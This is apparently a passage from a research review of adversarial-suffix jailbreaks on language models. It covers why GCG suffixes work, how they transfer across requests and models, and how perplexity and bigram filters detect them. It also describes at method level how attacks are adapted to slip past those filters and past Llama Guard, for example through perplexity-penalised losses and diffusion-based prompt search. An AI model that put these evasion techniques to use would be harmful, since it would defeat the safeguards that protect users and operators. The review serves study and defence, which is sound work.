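Success rose steeply with push on all four models. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 13 on Qwen2.5 3B, 18 on Vicuna 13B, 35 on Llama 2 7B and 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B. Some requests were also easier to jailbreak than others, especially on Vicuna, where requests that aligned only weakly with the refusal direction were the most vulnerable. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two after controlling for push. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation, so a suffix made for one topic can work on others.

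Push seems to have some causal effect on success, but a much smaller one than this correlation suggests. The researchers measured push just before the reply, on the same prompts whose outcomes it predicts, so it could partly be an early sign that the model is about to comply. To test whether push causes success, they added a reward for it to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% across 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, while the strongest settings lowered it.

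*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* drops the token-forcing loss and instead searches for suffixes that reduce activity along the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B. Reducing it in every layer and at every token worked better than doing so only at the layer and position where the direction best controls refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend on activity throughout the model, even if a single direction describes much of it.

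Different kinds of jailbreak, readable or not, have similar effects inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) recorded how jailbreaks such as role play, unusual formats and GCG suffixes change a model's activations. For each kind, they averaged the change over many requests to get a "jailbreak vector". On four models, the average similarity between these vectors was 0.49 to 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Subtracting one kind's vector while the model was running often made other kinds of jailbreak fail too, even when the vector came from GCG's unreadable suffixes.

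Most of the successful jailbreaks also reduced activity along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. But the kinds that reduced it most were not always the most successful, which seems to conflict with the strong effect of push. This may be because Ball, Hasrati and colleagues compared many suffixes of one kind on the same model, while Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared very different kinds of prompt, which can also succeed or fail for other reasons. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors made them only slightly less similar to one another, so they must also share something else.

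### Suffixes as ordinary features

A model may process an adversarial suffix much like a familiar instruction, even though the suffix looks like noise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They took 1,000 ordinary prompts, had a model rewrite the answers as poems or numbered lists, and removed anything harmful. They then optimised one suffix for each style, so that adding it to any prompt would produce an answer in that style. Finally, they added the suffixes to harmful requests.

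| Model | Style of the suffix | Harmless prompts answered in that style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | List | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | List | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Mistral has weak safety training, so the Llama 2 results are the better test. The two suffixes controlled the style of harmless answers about equally well, but only the list suffix overcame the model's refusals. A suffix trained without any harmful examples can therefore act as a jailbreak, though controlling style is not enough.

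To find out why the two suffixes differed, Zhao and colleagues used versions made of freely adjustable vectors, which showed the same contrast. They compared the model's final internal state on a harmful request plus suffix with its state on each alone. With the poem suffix, the combined state correlated at 0.95 with the request and 0.54 with the suffix. With the list suffix, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.78. Only the list suffix outweighed the request, much as GCG suffixes do in Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention measurements. A refusal may also be harder to fit into a numbered list than into a poem.

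Zhao and colleagues also looked for recognisable features in suffixes they had optimised on harmful requests and answers. One suffix made the model repeat itself. Another made it answer in the style of a BASIC program, so a prompt for tips on staying healthy produced numbered lines of code. Each suffix had its effect on 54% to 63% of harmless prompts. These are selected examples, so they show that attack suffixes can carry ordinary features but not how often they do. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had similarly found that part of one GCG suffix read like an instruction to begin with "Sure", though other suffixes had much less visible structure.

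### Gaps in safety training

Zou and colleagues suspected that safety training doesn't prevent adversarial suffixes from working because developers had trained their models mainly against tricks that people write by hand. A model could then learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without learning to refuse the same requests followed by strange text.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from the safety-trained chat version. The copy refused almost as well as the original, giving harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0%. But GCG broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original was much slower and harder to attack. So two models can look equally safe on ordinary requests but differ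 greatly under attack. The original had also been trained on human preferences between replies, and the other preference-trained models in the study were hard to break too.

However, role play and other readable jailbreaks also work, and they change activations in partly the same way, so the strangeness of the input can't be the whole explanation. A model that resisted every unreadable suffix could still have the weakness that readable jailbreaks exploit.

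Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Attention carries the suffix's influence to the start of the reply, where a feature such as a list format can outweigh the request and reduce activity along the refusal direction. Gaps in safety training would explain why the model still complies when this happens. The evidence is strongest for the role of attention, since blocking it stops nearly all attacks and restoring it makes most failed attacks succeed. There is weaker evidence that suffixes generally work through recognisable features.

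### What "transfer" can mean

Papers use "transfer" to mean that a suffix works on new requests, that it works on a new model, or that an algorithm finds new suffixes for a new model. An attack can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suffixes often work on requests they were not optimised for. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests, then tested them on 25 other AdvBench requests and four more benchmarks. On four models with safety fine-tuning but no preference training, the suffixes did better on the new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. They also worked on subjects absent from the original requests, such as hate speech, though noticeably less well on one of the benchmarks. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found some suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

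The algorithms that search for suffixes also carry over fairly well to other models. GCG can search for a new suffix on any model whose gradients are available, and some of the agent-designed optimisers in *Claudini* worked on models that the agents had never used. Whether a finished suffix works on another model is a separate question, and the evidence on it is much less consistent.

### The 2023 results on commercial models

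Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third using those models plus two Guanaco models. They then tested all three suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Text sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
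| With the better Vicuna suffix | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With all three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for two of the models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

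The best-known figures, in the last row, count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked on it, either one of the three short ones or the long one made by joining them. On GPT-4, the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests, compared with 8% with no attack. Joining the suffixes helped greatly on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, where the response was often a request to clarify the long input.

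The attack got more tries against PaLM-2 than against the other models. PaLM-2's replies varied from one sample to the next, so the team checked eight for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. If every request were equally vulnerable, a 5.4% chance of a harmful response per reply would produce the 36.1% in the table. Using four suffixes could yield up to 32 replies per request.

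The choice of source models probably also helped. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it resembled GPT-3.5 more than an unrelated model would. Zou and colleagues suggest this resemblance helps explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5, so they warn against concluding that the newer GPT-4 and Claude 2 were inherently more robust. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some prompts before they reached the model. In a separate comparison, however, the suffixes that transferred best on average came from models trained on Claude's output, so similarity to ChatGPT was not the only factor.

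Longer optimisation did not always improve transfer. During the run on four source models, success on the commercial models rose while the loss was falling quickly, then declined in the second half as the loss levelled off, apparently because the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the source models. Stopping earlier could therefore produce a suffix that transfers better, but an attacker would have to test suffixes on the other models to know when to stop.

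### Attempts to reproduce broad transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the optimisation with the same three sets of source models, making three suffixes for each set and allowing up to 24 hours per search. They tried the suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate. For example, if a model answers 8% of harmful requests without the suffix and 20% with it, the rise is 12 percentage points.

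Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three sets worked to some extent on MPT-7B, and those optimised only on Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco-7B. Transfer was especially poor to models with preference training. The average rise in success rate was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The team reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, although by then OpenAI could have trained its models against the published attack.

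Some details of the test could have made transfer look weaker. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge, and it misses many real successes. That could considerably lower a high success rate, but it probably wouldn't reduce it to zero. The time limit matters more when the source models are hard to attack. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, so they had little chance of working on others. Meade and colleagues conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes can't exist.

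Adversarial suffixes also performed poorly in an early version of the research on jailbreak vectors, described in the LessWrong post *Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024). They succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B, while the original GCG paper had reported more than 95%. A reader, Jannes Elstner, noticed the gap and asked whether a stricter standard of success explained it. Panickssery replied that the team had reused existing suffixes without optimising them again for the model and request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim".

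### What changes when the attacker optimises again

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery then ran GCG separately for each model and request, and report a success rate of 85.5% on Vicuna 13B. The 3% success rate with borrowed suffixes therefore doesn't show that the model resists adversarial suffixes in general. The comparison doesn't isolate transfer between models, though, because the new suffixes were also made for individual requests.

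A fresh search doesn't guarantee success either. It reached 58.8% on Qwen1.5 14B but only 12.8% on MPT-7B, and the researchers thought even the lower figure was too high. For MPT-7B, their main analysis used the reused suffix instead, which they found effective enough to include. Meade and colleagues had also found that suffixes transfer to this model, so it may be unusually vulnerable to reused suffixes.

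An attacker can also use a suffix from one model as the starting point for a search on another. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called DeGCG. It first searches for a suffix that makes one model begin its reply with a word such as "Sure", ignoring the rest of the target opening. It then continues the search on the second model with the full target opening. The two stages take 500 steps in total, the same as the ordinary search in the comparison. The table gives success rates on HarmBench test requests.

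| Target model | Ordinary GCG on the target | Suffix optimised on several models | DeGCG, starting on another model | DeGCG, both stages on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5% | 15.9% | 25.2% to 29.6% | 39.0% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 69.4% | 78.1% | 71.7% to 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Starling 7B | 81.2% | 74.5% | 82.4% to 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.4% | 84.1% | 78.6% to 86.8% | 84.3% |

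Starting the search from a suffix borrowed from another model helped on Llama 2, even though some of the source models split text into different tokens. Starting from a suffix found on Llama 2 itself helped more, so some of the benefit comes from working on the first word before the rest of the target. On Mistral, where the ordinary search already succeeded most of the time, two of the three borrowed suffixes gave slightly worse results.

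The second column seems to contradict Meade and colleagues, who found poor transfer to both Starling and OpenChat. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues counted every harmful reply, including any the model would have given without a suffix, while Meade and colleagues subtracted those. The source models, requests and judges also differed.

### What predicts transfer between models

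Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B, which is easier to break, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. How strongly Llama's suffixes pushed against the refusal direction also predicted which of them would work on Qwen. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama to show what distinguished them from the ones that failed.

A source model that is harder to jailbreak may therefore select for stronger suffixes, because weak ones fail on it. But a search on such a model may not find any working suffix, which probably explains why Meade and colleagues got no consistent transfer from models with preference training.

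In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this on a larger scale. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts from each of 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured a prompt's strength as the average StrongREJECT score of the source model's ten replies. They counted the prompt as successful on the target model if at least one of that model's ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

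To measure how similar two models were, the team recorded their activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then compared the two models' lists:

similarity = pairs of neighbours in both models / pairs of neighbours in either model

If 50 of a typical prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The prompts are harmless so that the measure doesn't just reflect whether both models refuse the same things.

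The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was never a poor predictor between highly similar models, but it was sometimes a good one between dissimilar models too, so low similarity doesn't protect a model. The link between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results cover jailbreaks in general, including readable ones, and they show how well strength ranks the prompts, not how many of them transfer.

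Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose by fine-tuning a source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They added examples of the source model's own refusals to preserve its safety training, and they never sent the target a harmful request during fine-tuning. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that shared neighbours rose from about 44 in 100 to about 59.

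In all three pairs of models tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the fine-tuned source model succeeded more often on the target than jailbreaks that were strong on the original source. GCG suffixes made on the fine-tuned source also transferred better. A loss of safety training in the source is unlikely to explain this, because it would have made more weak prompts count as strong, and the success rate of the strong group on the target should then have fallen.

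This supports Zou and colleagues' suggestion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies helped their suffixes reach GPT-3.5. It also means that an attacker without a source model similar to the target may be able to make one, though this requires collecting tens of thousands of harmless replies. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, in addition to any failure of safety training to cover unusual inputs. Their experiment is good evidence that shared representations help jailbreaks transfer, but it doesn't rule out that broader safety training would change those representations and remove the weakness.

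These open-model studies tested no model newer than 2024, so their results give little idea of how often a suffix from a small open model would break a commercial system in 2026. Size and stronger safety training may also matter. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, larger models resisted both ordinary suffix attacks and attacks on the refusal direction, but computing power was limited and a longer search might have succeeded.

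Transfer could also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a much smaller model could test prompts before they reach the main model. In its example, an AutoDAN prompt made for Llama 3 70B also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125m, which has less than 1/500 as many parameters. But OPT-125m has no safety training, so an unsafe reply from it might be due as much to the harmful request as to the jailbreak.

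## Measuring how unnatural the prompts are, and filtering them

GCG's suffixes look so unlike ordinary writing that a simple filter might stop them by measuring how improbable each prompt is and blocking the most improbable ones. Researchers built such filters within weeks of GCG's release in 2023 and caught nearly every GCG prompt. The filters also blocked some ordinary messages, and later attacks search for prompts that can get through.

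### The first perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues tested a simple filter that blocks a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt is above a threshold. They computed perplexity with the target model and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. Without a suffix, these harmful requests therefore always pass the filter, and refusing them depends on the model's safety training.

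A long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish from the plain filter, because the logarithm of perplexity is an average over all the tokens. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 and the text before it has a perplexity of 20. If that text is also 20 tokens long, the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(20 × 10,000), or about 447. If it is 180 tokens long, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 37.

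A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short pieces of the prompt separately and blocking the prompt if any piece scores too high. Jain and colleagues cut the text into pieces of ten tokens. A sliding window moves along the text in small steps, so a boundary between two pieces can't split the suffix. In the example above, a window that falls inside the suffix scores about 10,000 no matter how much text comes before it.

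On five small open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, got a similar result using GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which a service could do with any chat model. Of the 1,407 prompts they generated with GCG on Vicuna-7B, nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest were above 200, except for some that still ended in the row of exclamation marks the search starts with.

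### Ordinary messages that look like attacks

Jain and colleagues also ran their filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing how well models follow instructions. On average, the plain filter blocked 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the measuring model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless queries.

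Even the lower rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 contain a GCG suffix. If a filter blocks all 100 and 6.3% of the rest, it blocks about 6,300 harmless prompts, so more than 98% of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts. Proper English usually scored low. Code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols and languages other than English could score high, especially in short messages, and some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Pasted tables can probably score high too, since they consist largely of numbers and separators. Messages such as "Continue", "yes" and "thanks" had no valid score, because a single token has nothing before it from which a model could predict it. These messages make sense only as part of a conversation, which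 the filter wasn't given.

Length helps to separate GCG prompts from harmless prompts with very high perplexity. A GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a full request and a suffix, while many of these harmless prompts are only a few words long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. They scored it with F2, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. However, those prompts were all generated with GCG's default settings, and an attacker could use a suffix of a different length.

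NVIDIA offers a related check in NeMo Guardrails, its software library for protecting chat products. According to the feature's documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, the check looks separately at the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts and wrongly flagged 0.04% of prompts that were not jailbreaks. In the imaginary service above, that rate would mean about 40 false alarms instead of 6,300. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed that the check would catch 49 of them, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would catch new attacks. NVIDIA also warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on text in other languages.

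Jain and colleagues suggest that a service could pass prompts with high scores to another defence instead of rejecting them. For example, a second model could paraphrase the prompt before the target model sees it, which usually removes the suffix and keeps the request. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. On Guanaco-7B it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without a suffix. Paraphrasing also reduced the models' scores on ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%, which is a reason not to paraphrase every prompt. If the service paraphrases only the suspicious ones, a user whose prompt is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

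### Jailbreaks that read like ordinary prose

None of this helps against a jailbreak written in fluent prose. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, trying 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 recorded attempts, 346 of which succeeded.

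Two other defences in the same study rely on different signs of a machine-made suffix. Erase-and-Check deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on, and runs a safety classifier on each shortened version. If the attack is a suffix, one shortened version is the bare harmful request, which the classifier should recognise. The fluent jailbreaks succeeded exactly as often however many tokens the defence erased, because they had no suffix to remove. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the replies. This works against GCG because a few changed characters usually break its suffixes, but it made the fluent jailbreaks succeed more often. Pratap and colleagues used existing prompts that nobody had adapted to these defences, so an attacker who knew about them could presumably do at least as well.

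NVIDIA's library includes a second check, which flags long, predictable prompts rather than very improbable ones. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results. In NVIDIA's data, which include many human-written jailbreaks, this ratio averaged about 90 for jailbreaks and 27 for other prompts. With the threshold set at the jailbreak average, the check caught 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of other prompts.

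### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows that a service measures perplexity can include it in the search. Jain and colleagues tried this by giving GCG a combined loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

Here L_target is the usual token-forcing loss, L_perplexity measures how improbable the suffix is, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the plain filter but passed the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. Higher values of α made the suffixes useless as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the rate of passing the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

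This result was much better for the defender than those for image classifiers, where attacks adapted to a defence usually break it. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to weak text optimisers, which could not satisfy both parts of the loss at once, and wrote that this weakness might or might not change rapidly.

Their paraphrasing defence was easier to attack. With Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser, they used GCG to find an input that made the paraphraser reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string, so the string would reach the target model intact. The attack requires access to the paraphraser's weights, which a commercial service would normally keep secret.

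### A filter based on pairs of tokens

Before comparing attacks, researchers have to agree on a threat model, which defines what attackers know, what they may do and what resources they can use. Research on image attacks usually requires that a person not notice the change to the image. Jain and colleagues argue that this rule makes little sense for chat models, because nobody inspects the input, and that a limit on computation would be more realistic. But a service with a perplexity filter does inspect the input, and many attack papers already report perplexity as a measure of quality.

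Perplexity is an awkward standard because it depends on which language model computes it. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 5,000 real English prompts with four open models. The perplexity that 10% of the prompts exceeded was 245 on Mistral 7B, 304 on Llama 3 70B, 378 on Llama 3 8B and 536 on Qwen2.5 7B. With these levels as cutoffs, a prompt with a perplexity of 400 would pass the filter for Qwen2.5 7B and fail the other three. It is also hard to explain why a large neural network assigns a low probability to a particular word.

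Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replace the language model with a table of counts. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about one trillion tokens of text. Such a pair is a bigram, an N-gram with N = 2. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = (C(ab) + 1) / (C(a) + |V|)

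where C(ab) is the number of times the pair appears, C(a) is the number of times a appears, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The added 1 is called smoothing. Without it, a pair that never appears in the counts would have a probability of zero, and a single new pair would make the perplexity infinite. Adding |V| to the denominator keeps the probabilities after each token adding up to 1.

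The filter uses these probabilities to compute perplexity over windows of eight tokens. The threshold is 38,276, and 99.9% of ordinary text passes. This is far higher than the thresholds for GPT-2 or Llama because a bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it, so even ordinary sentences have high perplexity.

An example with invented counts shows how the score works. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, "red" appears 968,000 times, and "red door" appears 1,999 times. Then

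P(door | red) = (1,999 + 1) / (968,000 + 32,000) = 0.002

If "red" is never followed by "seventeen" in the counts, then

P(seventeen | red) = (0 + 1) / (968,000 + 32,000) = 0.000001

Now take a window of eight tokens in which every token has one of these two probabilities. The perplexity depends on how many of the pairs are new:

| Pairs never seen before | Perplexity of the window | Result |
|---|---|---|
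| 0 of 8 | 500 | Passes |
| 1 of 8 | about 1,300 | Passes |
| 4 of 8 | about 22,400 | Passes |
| 5 of 8 | about 57,800 | Blocked |

A defender can see which pairs caused a rejection by looking up their counts. A prompt also gets the same score whichever model is under attack. But the example shows how lenient the filter has to be to pass almost all ordinary text. With these counts, half the pairs in a window could be new and the window would still pass.

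### What happens when attacks adapt

Boreiko and colleagues first tried existing attacks unchanged. The filter stopped nearly all GCG and random-search prompts, and GCG's average success rate fell to about 1%. They then adapted each attack to the filter. A token search can adapt by considering only changes that keep the prompt below the threshold, which is quick to check because it only requires looking up counts. The table gives average attack success rates over ten models.

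| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The filter therefore stops attackers who don't know about it but has little effect on those who do. GCG kept about six-sevenths of its original success rate, and random search kept more than nine-tenths. The success rates of PAIR and BEAST didn't fall, presumably because their prompts were already predictable enough to pass the filter.

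The adapted token searches still did better than the methods built to produce readable text. An attacker who has to pass this filter would gain nothing by switching from GCG to PAIR or BEAST. Random search's lead is hard to interpret, because its score of 0.82 also reflects the attack's hand-written template, which was enough by itself to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo. GCG is a fairer test of token search alone, and it beat AutoDAN by only five points.

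The adapted GCG suffixes also remained unreadable. A search that avoids very rare token pairs can still combine uncommon ones, and Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks relied on infrequent pairs, including some typical of Reddit posts or code. A bigram filter can't detect that a text makes no sense as a whole if each pair of adjacent tokens is acceptable. A filter based on a language model uses more context and should be harder to get past in this way, but that only helps if optimisers can't produce text that is fluent over longer stretches.

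Other kinds of defence have also looked much stronger against fixed attacks than against adapted ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The papers that introduced most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

### Searching for fluent text

Some newer optimisers build fluency into the search. *LatentBreak* (2025) replaces words in the original request with others of similar meaning and adds no suffix. It chooses replacements that bring the model's internal representation of the request closer to that of harmless requests. In a test with a ten-token window filter set to block 0.5% of harmless prompts, the success rate of suffix attacks fell to almost zero, while *LatentBreak* kept much of its success.

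Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), by Turbal and colleagues, searches for prompts that make a model begin its reply with a target opening, as GCG does, but takes its candidate tokens from a diffusion language model. GCG shortlists the tokens that the gradient favours, and few of them fit the surrounding text. An ordinary language model predicts each token only from those before it. A diffusion model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text using the tokens before and after them, so it can suggest replacements that fit on both sides.

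The search starts with 80 blanks. At each step, GCD does the following:

1. Pick a quarter of the positions at random.
2. Ask the diffusion model for the 32 most likely tokens at each of them.
3. Choose a tenth of these suggestions at random, which gives 64 candidates.
4. Let the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks in each candidate, so that the target model has a complete text to read.
5. Keep the suggestion that gives the lowest loss.

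The fourth step is necessary because an ordinary chat model can't make sense of text with blanks. When Turbal and colleagues deleted the remaining blanks instead, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 85% to 65%. GCD needs the probabilities that the target model gives to a chosen opening, but not the model's gradients. Its average run time ranged from about 5 minutes on Mistral 7B to 37 minutes on Llama 3 70B.

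The loss is the token-forcing loss plus a perplexity penalty, much like the one Jain and colleagues tried with GCG. The penalty probably works better here because most candidates already fit their context, so the search can find one that lowers both parts of the loss. But the diffusion model still needs the penalty. On Llama 3 8B, removing it raised the average perplexity from 78 to 949 and lowered the success rate with a filter in place from 85.4% to 16.7%.

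Turbal and colleagues tested GCD on 48 harmful requests, with up to an hour of computation for each. Their filter used the target model to measure each prompt's perplexity and blocked prompts above a threshold that 10% of real user prompts exceed. The table gives success rates in per cent, according to the HarmBench classifier. Inpainting, an earlier attack, uses a diffusion model to fill in a prompt that could have led to a given harmful reply.

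| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 4.2 | 4.2 | 52.1 | 4.2 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 4.2 |
| GCG, with filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 4.2 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 20.8 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Inpainting | 22.9 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 29.2 |
| GCD | 85.4 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 70.8 |

The filter had no effect on the success rates of PAIR, AutoDAN, Inpainting or GCD. But it reduced the success rate of the plain requests on Mistral from 52.1% to 47.9%, so it blocked at least two requests that contained no attack. A filter this strict would also annoy users, since by design it rejects one real prompt in ten.

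GCD's lead over GCG is probably smaller than it looks in the table. To save memory, the team ran compressed versions of the target models, which seems to hurt GCG badly. GCG succeeded on 25% of requests on the uncompressed Llama 3 8B, but on none with the compressed version. GCD also had more chances to find a good reply, because it kept searching after its first success, had a judge model rate the replies to further successful prompts, and submitted the best one for the final evaluation. With only 48 requests, each one changes the success rate by about two percentage points. GCD's rate on Llama 3 70B was 70.8% on those requests and 82.7% on a larger set of 98.

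Turbal and colleagues tested the prompts on only four models, all small or medium-sized open ones from 2023 and 2024, and did not check whether the prompts transfer to others. A commercial service could combine several filters with limits on the number of attempts and human review of suspicious accounts.

Prompts adapted to one filter don't necessarily get past another. Turbal and colleagues also tested GCD against Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for harmful content instead of improbable text. On Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard blocked every GCD prompt when the search didn't use the classifier's score. When the search did use it, GCD succeeded on 87.5% of requests. The prompts' average perplexity rose from 78 to 123, still well below the perplexity filter's threshold of 378.

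### Fluency and the original request

Turbal and colleagues describe three ways a jailbreak can fail. A filter may catch it because its text is so improbable, the model may not comply, or the request may drift into something milder. They call this last failure a "jailbreak tax". Fixing one problem tends to make another worse. PAIR's fluent prompts often change the request, while GCG keeps it word for word but adds a strange suffix.

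In the Purple Problem, a model is trained to avoid the word "purple". A fluent prompt might ask it to describe the colour of lavender fields at dusk, but the model could write a paragraph without using the word. A GCG suffix makes the model begin with the required word, "Purple", but any perplexity filter would detect the suffix. GCD searches for a fluent prompt that also makes this opening very likely.

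In GCD, the diffusion model writes all 80 tokens of the prompt, following instructions that describe the request, so the request's original wording is not kept. The prompt stays tied to the request mainly through the target opening, which restates the request, as GCG's does. The search counts a prompt as successful only if the attacked model produces that opening exactly. This limits drift but can't rule it out, because the attacked model can restate the request and then give a vague answer.

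To check whether GCD's advantage came only from a lenient yes-or-no judge, the team used the StrongREJECT grader, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is. GCD averaged between 0.66 and 0.82 on the four models. It scored highest of any method on three of them, while AutoDAN did slightly better on Qwen2.5 (0.81 against 0.78). GCD's advantage therefore doesn't come only from a lenient judge. However, the judge model that helped choose the prompts also checked for substantive replies, so the selection favoured prompts that would do well on this kind of measure.

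### Predictable text that nobody would write

The requests with exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's data are a harmless example of unnatural text that passes a perplexity filter. They ended in 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces, which hardly anyone would write, but had perplexities below 18, much lower than many ordinary questions. The repetition lowers perplexity because a language model can easily predict each mark after the first few. The adapted GCG suffixes that pass the bigram filter are an example from real attacks, since they are still strings of unrelated words and fragments.

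GCD's prompts are harder to dismiss because they are readable and score well within the normal range for real prompts. But a search of up to 800 steps selected their exact words for their effect on one model. A perplexity of 78 over 80 tokens means that the model would generate that exact text about once in 10¹⁵¹ attempts. The same is true of almost any ordinary message of that length with a similar perplexity, and people very rarely send the same 80 tokens as someone else, so this low probability doesn't make the prompt unusual.

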